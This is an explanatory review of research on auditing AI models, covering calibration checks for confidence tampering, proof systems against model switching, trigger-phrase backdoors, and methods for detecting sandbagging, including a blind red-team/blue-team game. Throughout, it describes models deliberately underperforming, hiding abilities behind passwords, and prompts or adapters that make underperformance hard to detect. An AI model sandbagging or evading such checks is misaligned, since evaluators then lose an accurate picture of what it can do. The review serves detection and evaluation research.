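Checking each bin separately helps, because the errors of 0.11 and 0.09 in the affected bins are well above the overall ECE. But the limit for each bin should depend on how many cases it contains, because a fixed limit can fail an honest model by chance. If a bin contains ten cases with a confidence of 0.55, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The income test had 9,769 people, about 820 of them in the targeted group. If one bin held all 820, the standard deviation would be only about two points. With 500 people in the test, the group would have about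 42, and the standard deviation would be nearly eight points, almost as large as the error the auditor is looking for.

Whether a calibration check catches the tampering should also depend on how well calibrated the model was to begin with. The published results give the error in the affected bin only after tampering, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.09 error in the income data was there before.

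### Weaker tampering is harder to detect but less useful

The researchers also varied how far they lowered the model's confidence. The table shows the results for willows, and the last column gives the overlap between their confidence scores and those for other pictures. With no overlap, the provider could set a threshold that rejects every willow and nothing else.

| Confidence aimed for on willows | Accuracy on willows | ECE | Error in affected bin | Overlap |
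|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 91.98% | 0.066 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 6.11% | 0.070 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.19 | 92.15% | 0.182 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| 0.53 | 92.21% | 0.128 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.81 | 92.29% | 0.068 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A confidence of 0.05 is chance level for 20 categories, so the model can no longer pick out the right answer. ECE hardly changes, because accuracy falls along with confidence. An accuracy check on willows would catch this, so an auditor should check both accuracy and calibration.

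At 0.81, overall ECE is almost back to its original value, and only the bin error is still a possible sign of tampering. But a threshold high enough to reject willows would also reject many other pictures, which is a drawback for the provider. How much this matters depends on the data. For the faces, the overlap at the weakest setting was 0.91, which makes the manipulation nearly useless. For willows it was only 0.26, so a provider willing to turn away some other people could still achieve much of its aim.

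### The reference data have to cover the affected group

When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from the reference data, the tampering became steadily harder to detect. Even with the whole group gone, the models were still slightly underconfident, probably because the change had spilled over to similar cases, but this underconfidence is too weak to rely on as a sign of tampering.

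This is a serious limit because the auditor usually doesn't know which group to look for. If the provider has targeted one applicant in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten targeted applicants. The provider could supply the reference data more cheaply, but *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) points out that a dishonest provider can put together an easy dataset on which its model does well.

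Even good coverage may not be enough if the auditor pools everyone in the same bin. Suppose 400 applicants have a confidence of 0.55. That score is accurate for 300 of them, since the model is right about 55% of that group. The other 100 are the lender's targets, and the model is right about 90% of them. Overall, it is right about 255 of the 400, or 64%, so the bin has a calibration error of 0.09. The lender could then raise the confidence of all 400 to 0.64 and the threshold for abstaining to 0.65. The bin would now be calibrated, but the lender would still turn away the same 400 people.

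Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that the usual ways of recalibrating a model keep its confidence scores in the same order, so a model that abstains on a fixed share of cases abstains on the same ones as before. To catch the lender, the auditor would have to check calibration within the targeted group, where confidence is 0.64 and accuracy is 90%. Checking for calibration across many chosen subgroups, known as multicalibration, needs more data than a pooled check, and the auditor still has to choose the right subgroups. Setting the abstention threshold before the audit would also make this trick harder.

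### A failed check does not show intent

Models can be miscalibrated for innocent reasons, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of tampering. The direction of the error is useful in that investigation because their manipulation makes a model underconfident, so an overconfident bin would need some other explanation. ECE doesn't show the direction because it uses only the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

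Passing the check doesn't show that the lender treats people fairly either. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstaining on low confidence also tends to affect small subgroups more, even when nobody has tampered with the scores. If the model was trained on few applicants from a subgroup, its low confidence about them may be justified. Its scores would then be well calibrated, but those applicants would still face the extra reviews.

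### What the proof costs

The proof is practical for the small models in the loan and income tests. The researchers ran both sides of it on one laptop. At 0.73 seconds per person, the proof would take about two hours for the 9,769 people in the income data, and the two sides would exchange about 47 gigabytes. The face model is much larger, and the researchers estimate that the proof would take 333 seconds per picture, or 18 days for the 4,741 test pictures. They suggest sharing the work among several machines or using fewer reference cases, but fewer cases would make the bins noisier.

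Language models are larger still, and proofs for them are slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for a 16-token input took 104 seconds with GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds with GPT-2 Large, both small models by current standards. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing proof system needed 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a check with 10,000 questions would take 45 days. The paper's own method is far faster, but its security depends on an assumption about neural networks instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

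The computation needed for these proofs may be falling quickly. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reported in August 2026 that its system handled 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. If the system can generate proofs at that rate, 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each would take about ten hours. It rounds the numbers in the model's matrix multiplications to integers, which can shift probabilities slightly, so the provider would need to serve customers the same rounded model that the auditor checked.

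The proof also has to cover the model that customers use. A lender could commit to an honest model for the audit and use another for its applicants, which Franzese and colleagues call model switching. In their system, OATH, customers leave a commitment to each query, so the provider can't alter the record later. The auditor picks some of the recorded answers at random, and the provider has to prove that they came from the committed model. If the lender had used a different model for 1% of applicants and this changed their results, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing it, however many applicants there were. Although OATH tests fairness between groups rather than calibration, the same checks could verify that confidence scores came from the audited model.

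Godinot and colleagues propose a less demanding defence that needs no proof about the model. The provider has to answer a much larger set of questions, and the auditor retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides its choice from the provider. A dishonest provider then has to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing. The auditor can also include questions whose answers it already knows from using the public service, and any mismatch reveals the falsification.

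### Confidence that changes only with certain inputs

Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in four language models. When a short trigger phrase was present, the backdoor raised the models' uncertainty on at least 97% of test questions, but it did not affect their accuracy on clean questions, which lacked the phrase. Such a model could therefore pass a calibration check on clean questions, however many the auditor used.

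An attacker can also alter the model's inputs instead of the model itself. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) shows that altered inputs can raise or lower an image classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. Confidential Guardian would not detect this, because the committed model has not been tampered with. Requiring higher confidence before acting on an answer isn't a reliable defense either. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, a stricter threshold rejected more answers, but some of the wrong answers caused by injected text still had high enough confidence to pass.

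Confidence that a model states in words is also vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that attacks on this confidence also frequently changed the models' answers, so an ordinary accuracy check has some chance of detecting them.

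## Do deliberate failures look different from real weakness?

A sandbagging model has to miss questions it could have answered correctly. Van der Weij and colleagues easily induced this by telling leading models to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. Van der Weij and colleagues also got models to aim for a particular score, but had only mediocre success in training a model to imitate a weaker one.

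A target score determines only how many questions a sandbagger gets wrong. To pass for a weaker model, it also has to fail the right questions, mostly the hard ones, and make plausible mistakes on them. An auditor may be able to detect a sandbagger that hits its target score with the wrong pattern of errors. Most of the studies below therefore measure accuracy profiles or count how often a model chooses each answer letter, and they hardly address calibration.

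### Scoring worse than a guess

Clinicians have a similar problem with people who feign memory loss or deafness. One solution is a forced-choice test, where the person has to pick one of two answers to each question. Someone who really can't remember should get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right probably knows which answers to avoid. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would be wrong ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

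Multiple-choice tests for models need a slightly more careful argument, because a model may ignore the question and still favour certain letters. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, work out the lowest score such a model should expect. Let $p_c$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is letter $c$, and let $q_c$ be the share of questions on which the model chooses $c$. If the model's choices have nothing to do with the correct answers, then

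$$\text{expected score}=\sum_c p_c\,q_c\;\ge\;\min_c p_c .$$

The $q_c$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $p_c$ and can't be lower than the smallest $p_c$. A model that answers without using any knowledge of the correct answers therefore gets its lowest expected score by always choosing the letter that is least often correct. If that letter is D, and D is correct on 23.7% of questions, the model scores 23.7%.

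An actual score can still fall below this floor by chance. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 four-option questions and shuffles the options each time, so that the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position. If a model's choices don't depend on which answer is correct, its score follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.25\times0.75}\approx4.3$.

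| Right answers out of 100 | Chance of a score this low or lower without using the truth |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 17 | 3.8% |
| 14 | 0.54% |
| 10 | 0.014% |

An evaluator who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would flag a score of 14 or less.

A score far below chance is strong evidence that the model's answers depend on the correct ones, but a score at or above chance doesn't show that the model was trying. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It knows the answers to 80 and guesses the other 20, getting five of them right, so its honest score is 85. If it deliberately fails 60 of the 80 questions it knows, it scores 20 + 5 = 25, which is the expected score from guessing every answer.

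A very low score doesn't prove intent either. The model may be following an instruction to answer wrongly, or there may be a mistake in the answer key or in the software that reads the model's answers. Questions built around popular misconceptions can also lead an honest but weak model to choose wrong answers more often than it would by guessing.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in laboratory studies, forced choice tests catch 40% to 60% of people who are feigning and correctly clear about 95% of those who aren't. Many of the rest escape because they guess how the test works and mix right and wrong answers. But people trying to imitate chance switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected from guessing. When students feigned red-green colour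 blindness over 100 trials, counting these switches distinguished them from simulated guessers with an AUC of 0.69. A language model that mixes its answers may not show the same pattern.

### Small models favour certain positions

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the clinical test on three small language models. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics, first honestly and then with an instruction to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

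Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by moving towards the middle of the list rather than avoiding the right answers, choosing E on 31.8% of questions and F on 26.1%. Cacioli measured this shift with normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the letters a model chose over the whole test, divided by its maximum of $\log 10$. A value of 1 means the model used all ten letters equally often. Llama's fell from 0.977 to 0.793. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction to fail raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

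When Cacioli told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen and Phi scored below 10% in seven of their eight tests, and as low as 2.4%. They could find the right answer and avoid it, but they didn't do so when given a general request to underperform. Llama did act on the general request, but it never scored below 10% under any instruction.

The options had a fixed order in this experiment, so the wrong answers around E and F might have been more tempting than the others. In a follow-up, Cacioli moved every option to a new position and found almost the same preferences for particular letters. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.027 between these two runs and 0.386 between the honest run and the deliberately bad one.

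The evidence for individual questions was weaker. Cacioli had decided beforehand to call the behaviour position-tracking only if Llama kept the same letter on more than half the questions after the rotation. It did so on 37.3%, so the official result was ambiguous. Llama seems strongly biased towards certain positions, but the content of a question can still override that bias.

Counting how often Llama chose each answer letter would have revealed its deliberate failure without confidence scores or an answer key. But the method worked on only one model, under one very explicit instruction. Cacioli also doesn't know how often other stressful or adversarial prompts would make an honest model favour certain letters, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

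### A model weakened to a chosen score

Gan and colleagues studied a more deliberate failure by lowering a model's score to a chosen level and comparing its mistakes with those of a model that was really weaker. Their benchmark, CapLadder, has 1,985 questions in four groups: mathematics, programming, four-option reasoning questions, and tool use, where the model must write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. To estimate each question's difficulty, they collected answers from six open models, each at two randomness settings, and fitted the item-response formula described earlier.

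The model they weakened was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the comparison was Qwen3-1.7B. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make the larger model imitate the smaller one. They could then turn the adapter up or down like a dial:

$$W_\alpha = W+\alpha BA,$$

where $W$ is a layer's original weights, $BA$ is the change made by the adapter and $\alpha$ is its strength. At $\alpha=0$ the model is unchanged, at $\alpha=1$ it behaves as trained, and above 1 the change is exaggerated.

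On reasoning questions that Gan and colleagues had not used to set the dial, the model missed the requested score by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Cruder methods failed. Asking this model to hit a given score had almost no effect, and sampling its answers more randomly lowered its score by at most 13 points.

The pattern of mistakes was less convincing. Van der Weij and colleagues had suggested looking at accuracy by difficulty, and this comparison does so at roughly equal overall accuracy:

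| Model | All reasoning questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, throttled | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, truly weaker | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The throttled model solved 41% of the hard questions, compared with 15% for the truly weaker one, and it failed more of the easy ones. It was probably tested on only about 57 hard questions, so the 41% has a standard error of 6.5 points, but a 26-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

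People who feign impairment can make a similar mistake. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the questions ranged from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest people did steadily worse as the questions got harder. People who were feigning scored below chance on the easy questions and rose towards chance on the hard ones.

### Turning the pattern into an alarm

An auditor can turn this kind of oddity into a single number, a person-fit statistic. Suppose a model's overall results imply a 95% chance of passing an easy question and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. There are two ways to pass exactly one of them, and both give the same score. Passing the easy one and failing the hard one has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while the reverse has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The statistic adds up the logarithms of such probabilities over the whole test and compares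 the total with what is normal for a model of that ability.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested an alarm on 196 questions that ask for help with something harmful. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, and they set the alarm to flag 10% of ordinary models. The alarm caught 90% of cases when the instruction applied only to one category of harm, and 97% when it applied only if a trigger phrase appeared. When the instruction applied to every question, the alarm caught only 35%, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary cautious model. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those cases, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind.

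These are good results for a test that needs no confidence scores, but they concern refusals rather than knowledge. A refusal counts as correct here, so the models were raising their scores instead of lowering them. They were also following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the test might choose its answers more carefully.

### Errors that pile up on one letter

CapLadder's throttled model also favoured one letter. At the setting in the table above, it answered D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. The bias grew as the researchers increased the throttling. At the most extreme setting, up to 97% of the model's new errors were D, and its accuracy was 23.7%, exactly the share of questions for which D was correct. The same method made two Llama models default to A.

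The cause was that the adapter had learned to add a nearly constant amount to the raw score of one letter, D. At half strength, D's score rose by 1.14 on average, while the scores of the other letters changed by 0.4 at most. Gan and colleagues measured the average shift on half of the questions and subtracted it on the other half. At a stronger setting, this raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2%, so the model had kept much of the ability it appeared to have lost.

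This shift should affect calibration, although Gan and colleagues didn't measure it. Suppose a model assigns B and D a probability of 0.5 each. Adding 1.14 to D's raw score multiplies its odds by $e^{1.14}=3.1$, which raises its probability to 0.76. If the original probabilities were calibrated, D is still right only half the time. A reliability diagram for the questions on which the model answers D would show this as overconfidence.

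The effect might even appear before accuracy falls. At half strength, D's score had risen by 1.14, but the model's accuracy on the reasoning questions was still 88.7%, the same as before. An auditor would have missed the change by checking only accuracy, but could have seen it by comparing the probabilities of the four letters with the original model's. This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a shift in confidence that reveals sandbagging, and testing it would take little effort.

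A developer who knows about the letter check can subtract the shift too. Doing so reduced D's share from 70% to 13%, though another letter then reached 35%. It also undid about half of the throttling, so the developer would have to find another way to lower the score.

### Frontier models that overdo it

Gan and colleagues also asked much stronger models to miss questions on purpose. In the prompt, they gave the model a target score, explained that it would see each question separately, and told it to decide each time whether to get the question right. The table shows the scores on 250 reasoning questions.

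| Score requested | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not reported |

Both models did not follow the request at first and then failed far too often. A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250, while guessing would give about 60. The below-chance test easily detects this. It also detects Gemini's 12.8%, about four standard deviations below the floor of 23.7%. Claude's 22.4% is below the floor too, but by less than one standard deviation, so it could be chance.

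Unlike Llama-3-8B, these models evidently found the right answer and avoided it, as Cacioli had expected sandbaggers to do. The below-chance test may therefore work better on capable models than on small ones, as long as the capable models sandbag carelessly enough to score below chance.

A small change to the prompt removed the evidence of deliberate failure. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner who often gets things wrong, its score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%. Neither the below-chance test nor a count of letters would have flagged this, because the score was still above the 25% expected from guessing and the answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

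### Failures that looked natural

On tool use, the throttled Qwen model failed much like the weaker one. Gan and colleagues took the requests that the original model got right and sorted the new mistakes by type, such as a wrong value or a missing field. The divergence between the two models' mistakes was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The throttled model's accuracy also fell more naturally as difficulty rose. A request to a piece of software has many parts, so the adapter has no single letter to favour. It isn't clear how general this is, because the comparison model in the Llama version could barely use tools.

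On reasoning questions, the throttled and weaker models also made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, with a divergence of 0.00. Two annotators sorted 740 written answers by kind of mistake without knowing which model had produced them, and they agreed closely. Gan and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to guess which model had written each answer, so the study doesn't show whether people could tell the two apart.

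Even the match in proportions is weaker evidence than it looks. Gan and colleagues included a deliberately sabotaged model to show that the categories could reveal unnatural failures. Its divergence was 0.21 for reasoning and tool use combined, but only 0.02 on the reasoning questions alone, so the categories may be too coarse to reveal much about reasoning failures. A model can make each mistake look reasonable while the whole set is still odd, and a person reading one answer at a time might not notice.

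### To hit a target, a model has to know what it can do

To deliberately score 50% on a test, a model has to predict how many questions it will fail by accident. If it fails half of them on purpose, the accidental failures will push its score below 50%. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) works out what happens if the prediction is wrong.

Suppose the model estimates that it has a probability $\hat p_i$ of getting question $i$ right, and its target overall score is $T$. One strategy is to answer honestly with probability $T/\hat p_i$ and fail on purpose the rest of the time. By its own estimate, it will then get each question right with probability $T$. If it expects to get 90% right and its target is 45%, it answers honestly half the time. But if the model is overconfident, it will score below its target. With a true ability of only 60%, for example,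 it will score 30%.

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to predict their own success on programming tasks, then calculated what they would score if they used those predictions to imitate GPT-4.1. All of them would have scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model in the comparison, even if they had seen all the questions in advance and failed only the least promising ones. No model actually sandbagged in this study, but the calculations help explain why van der Weij and colleagues found that models could hit a target score fairly well. Their test used questions the models could always answer, so the models couldn't be overconfident. An evaluator who wants sandbaggers to undershoot should therefore include questions that are too hard for them.

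Later studies also find that models overestimate themselves:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), the same team found that every model was overconfident on 1,140 programming tasks, although most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve. Newer models were not generally better, but the Claude models were improving.
- Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41.
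- In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the mean confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, and the actual success rate was 31%.

GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks on the easier of the two benchmarks, after predicting it would solve about 86%. If it aimed for 50%, it would score roughly 42%. That miss is much smaller than the ones Barkan and colleagues calculated, and an auditor would have trouble noticing it. A low score is suspicious only if the auditor has a good idea of what the model should have scored.

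Someone who knows about the overconfidence can also correct for it. Gan and colleagues got within 1.9 points of their targets because they first measured the model's accuracy at several settings of the dial. When they used the same setting on two other benchmarks, they missed by 14.2 points on average. A developer who tunes a model to reach a deliberately low score on a public test may therefore miss the target on a private one. A model that learned to correct its own estimates wouldn't need the developer's help, so better calibration could make sandbagging harder to detect.

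### Instructed and spontaneous failure

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to fail or trained it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such results are little evidence of whether models sandbag of their own accord. It compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. The paper notes that van der Weij and colleagues compared models instructed to underperform with models instructed to answer correctly. A difference between the two could arise simply because "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible".

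The objection is partly fair. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models *can* underperform selectively, which matters if a developer might instruct them to, but this doesn't establish how often models do so without being told. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which reports a blind test of detection methods, likewise calls models trained to underperform an "imperfect proxy" for strategic sandbagging.

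The objection also limits what an auditor can learn from the patterns above. Llama-3-8B drifted towards the middle of the list, the adapter pushed its model onto one letter, Claude and Gemini avoided the right answers, and GPT-5.6 playing a beginner left no obvious trace. The pattern depended on the model and on how the researchers made it fail. Auditors have no particular reason to expect a model that sandbags spontaneously to repeat any of these patterns.

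Some experiments give the model a reason to fail rather than telling it to. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) used ordinary data-analysis questions but added a note describing them as a test of dangerous abilities on which a high score would count against the model. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. This rose to 96% after further training on synthetic documents that taught it that such tests have real consequences and that high scores are penalized.

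Simple obedience is a weaker explanation here, because neither the goal nor the note included an instruction to fail. But the researchers supplied the motive and made it obvious. The rise from 43% to 96% shows how much the result depends on what a model believes about the test, and an auditor usually can't know what the model believes.

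## Can evaluators expose sandbagging by disturbing or retraining the model?

If a model's answers don't show whether it is holding back, an evaluator can damage the model slightly, retrain it on a few correct answers, or rephrase the questions, then see whether its answers improve. A model that is really weak should gain little, while a sandbagging model may suddenly do much better. The evaluator causes this shift on purpose, and nearly all the experiments measure it in accuracy, not calibration.

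### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues developed a test called noise injection, which damages a model at random and looks for an improvement. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a test and record its accuracy.
2. Add a small random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$.
3. Give the altered model the same test.
4. Repeat with other random draws and other values of $\sigma$.
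5. Divide the best accuracy at any noise level by the original accuracy.

The result is the improvement ratio,

$$\xi=\frac{\max_\sigma \mathrm{acc}(\sigma)}{\mathrm{acc}(0)}.$$

Training adjusts an honest model's weights to make it perform well, so adding random noise to them usually makes the model worse. In a sandbagging model, something in the weights or the prompt also holds performance down. If the noise disrupts that mechanism before it damages the underlying ability, accuracy rises instead of falling.

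Tice and colleagues found that sandbagging models sometimes improved under noise, while honest ones tended to get worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that accuracy typically doubled under noise in models that were merely following an instruction to underperform.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers tried a variant of the method on Cedar and Oak, two password-locked models they had trained to underperform. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied a lot from task to task, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios followed bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would miss about 40% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tests,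 but noise often improved its performance even after the researchers had used the password to stop it sandbagging.

Part of the difference may arise because the ratio uses the best of several scores, which is usually too high by chance. Suppose the noise has no effect, and an evaluator tests a model at ten noise levels with 100 fresh questions each. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the best score will average about 86%, for a ratio of 1.08. If its true accuracy is 30%, the best score will average about 37%, for a ratio of 1.24. Using the same questions each time reduces this error but may not remove it. Since a sandbagging model scores low by design, its ratio will tend to be higher even if the noise uncovers no hidden ability. An evaluator should therefore compare its ratio with those of honest models that score equally badly.

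### Retraining on correct answers

Noise injection doesn't require examples of good answers. If an evaluator has some, retraining the model on them usually works better.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested retraining in 2024 on their password-locked models. They trained the models on correct answers without using the password, then measured how much of the hidden performance returned. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration often restored most of it. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they needed a few hundred. A worked solution gives the model much more information about how to answer than the single letter that answers a multiple-choice question, which the model can easily memorise.

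One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so if its score on programming problems jumps after it is given one, it probably had most of the ability already. But the jump doesn't show that the model was hiding the ability on purpose. It may have misunderstood the required format, or never learnt to use its knowledge on that kind of question.

The quality of the demonstrations matters too. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed the weaker one but didn't reach their own full performance, however many answers they saw. This could be a serious problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone who could write the demonstrations. An evaluator who can't produce good answers but can recognise them may be able to use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. In their experiments,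 reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance as long as the weak demonstrations the model started from were good enough.

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities, and they wanted to recover those abilities. An evaluator who only suspects a model of sandbagging also has to avoid false positives.

### A blind test with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested both skills in a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hacks into a practice system to find hidden text.

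Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password. An honest model could be at most five points worse than the model it came from, but the red team could give it odd habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team had the models' weights and a small, trusted reference model, Llama-3.1-8B. It wasn't allowed to compare the five models with one another, and it didn't know how the red team had trained them or what the passwords were.

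In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one.

| Model | What the red team made | Sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate without retraining | Estimate with retraining |
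|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | A model that overuses double negatives and repeats the answer options | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | A large model that imitates a small one on most tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | A model that sometimes switches language while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | A model with Baobab's habits that underperforms only on capture-the-flag exercises | Yes | 93% | 49% |
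| Yew | A copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It even wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average, but one or none right 19% of the time, so a single game isn't enough to show that the methods were worse than guessing.

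The blue team was poorly calibrated. In the first phase, it gave four models at least a 91% probability of sandbagging, but only one of them, Oak, was. The rule for winning probably encouraged the team to exaggerate. Its success with Oak was also partly luck. The team was 92% sure that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test, but Oak was actually sandbagging on the capture-the-flag exercises, which the team had given only 75%.

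### How honest models came to look guilty

Reading the answers produced both a missed sandbagger and false alarms. Cedar imitated a weaker model well enough that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its output. An AI agent that the blue team used to compare answers reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, an honest model, partly because Baobab's science score of 49.9% was so close to 50%. The blue team also suspected Yew, which was functionally identical to the reference model, because it kept repeating commands that had already failed and the team expected a larger model to do better.

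The blue team had done much better in an easier trial game. It caught one of two sandbagging models by reading their answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest ones. The honest models in that game had no misleading habits, and at least one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

In the main game, the blue team relied most on prompting. It gave each model worked examples and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for unexpected improvements. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less than Yew and the reference model. With so many combinations of prompt, model and test, the blue team couldn't repeat each one often enough to tell real gains from chance. An eight-point gain for Oak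 on the capture-the-flag exercises did lead the team to its one correct answer.

The most useful evidence in the first phase came from deception probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The blue team trained them to distinguish activity recorded while a model played an honest character from activity recorded while it played a dishonest one. The probes correctly gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. But Baobab's and Oak's double negatives also set off the probes, and the blue team didn't trust the method enough to act on it.

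An evaluator can also ask a model whether it is sandbagging. The blue team tried this without success, and results from a follow-up suggest why. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which the red team had used to make both Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three, saying for example that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six, while three other ordinary models made no false confessions. Cedar denied having a password that unlocked better performance. Confessions and denials from Llama models are therefore both weak evidence.

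The blue team didn't test calibration. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that confidence and difficulty checks missed fine-tuned sandbagging models. However, only two of the models were underperforming when tested, and the confidence check didn't use the kind of question the models were trained to fail.

### What one demonstration revealed

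In the second phase, the blue team picked a question that was difficult for the suspect model and got a correct answer from one of Anthropic's Claude models. The team trained the suspect model repeatedly on this one answer, tested it at several points during training, and kept the version that improved most.

After retraining, Cedar improved on test after test, with the largest gains where it had been sandbagging the most. Each time, it ended up above the level that the password unlocked. This raised the blue team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Retraining also helped clear Maple.

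The blue team trained Oak on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement in its hacking, and wrongly cleared it. The team ran out of time before it could retrain Oak on a capture-the-flag exercise. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They think this result would have persuaded the blue team that Oak was sandbagging, and that retraining would probably also have lowered the team's suspicion of Yew.

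A single demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the hard science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. A sandbagging model under these rules might have been hiding as little as 10 points, so a gain of that size could come from a sandbagging model or an honest one. The blue team also kept the best version each time, which inflated the gains slightly because the best of several noisy scores is too high.

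Noughts and crosses was an even worse test. One demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, whether or not they had been sandbagging. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the game it had seen.

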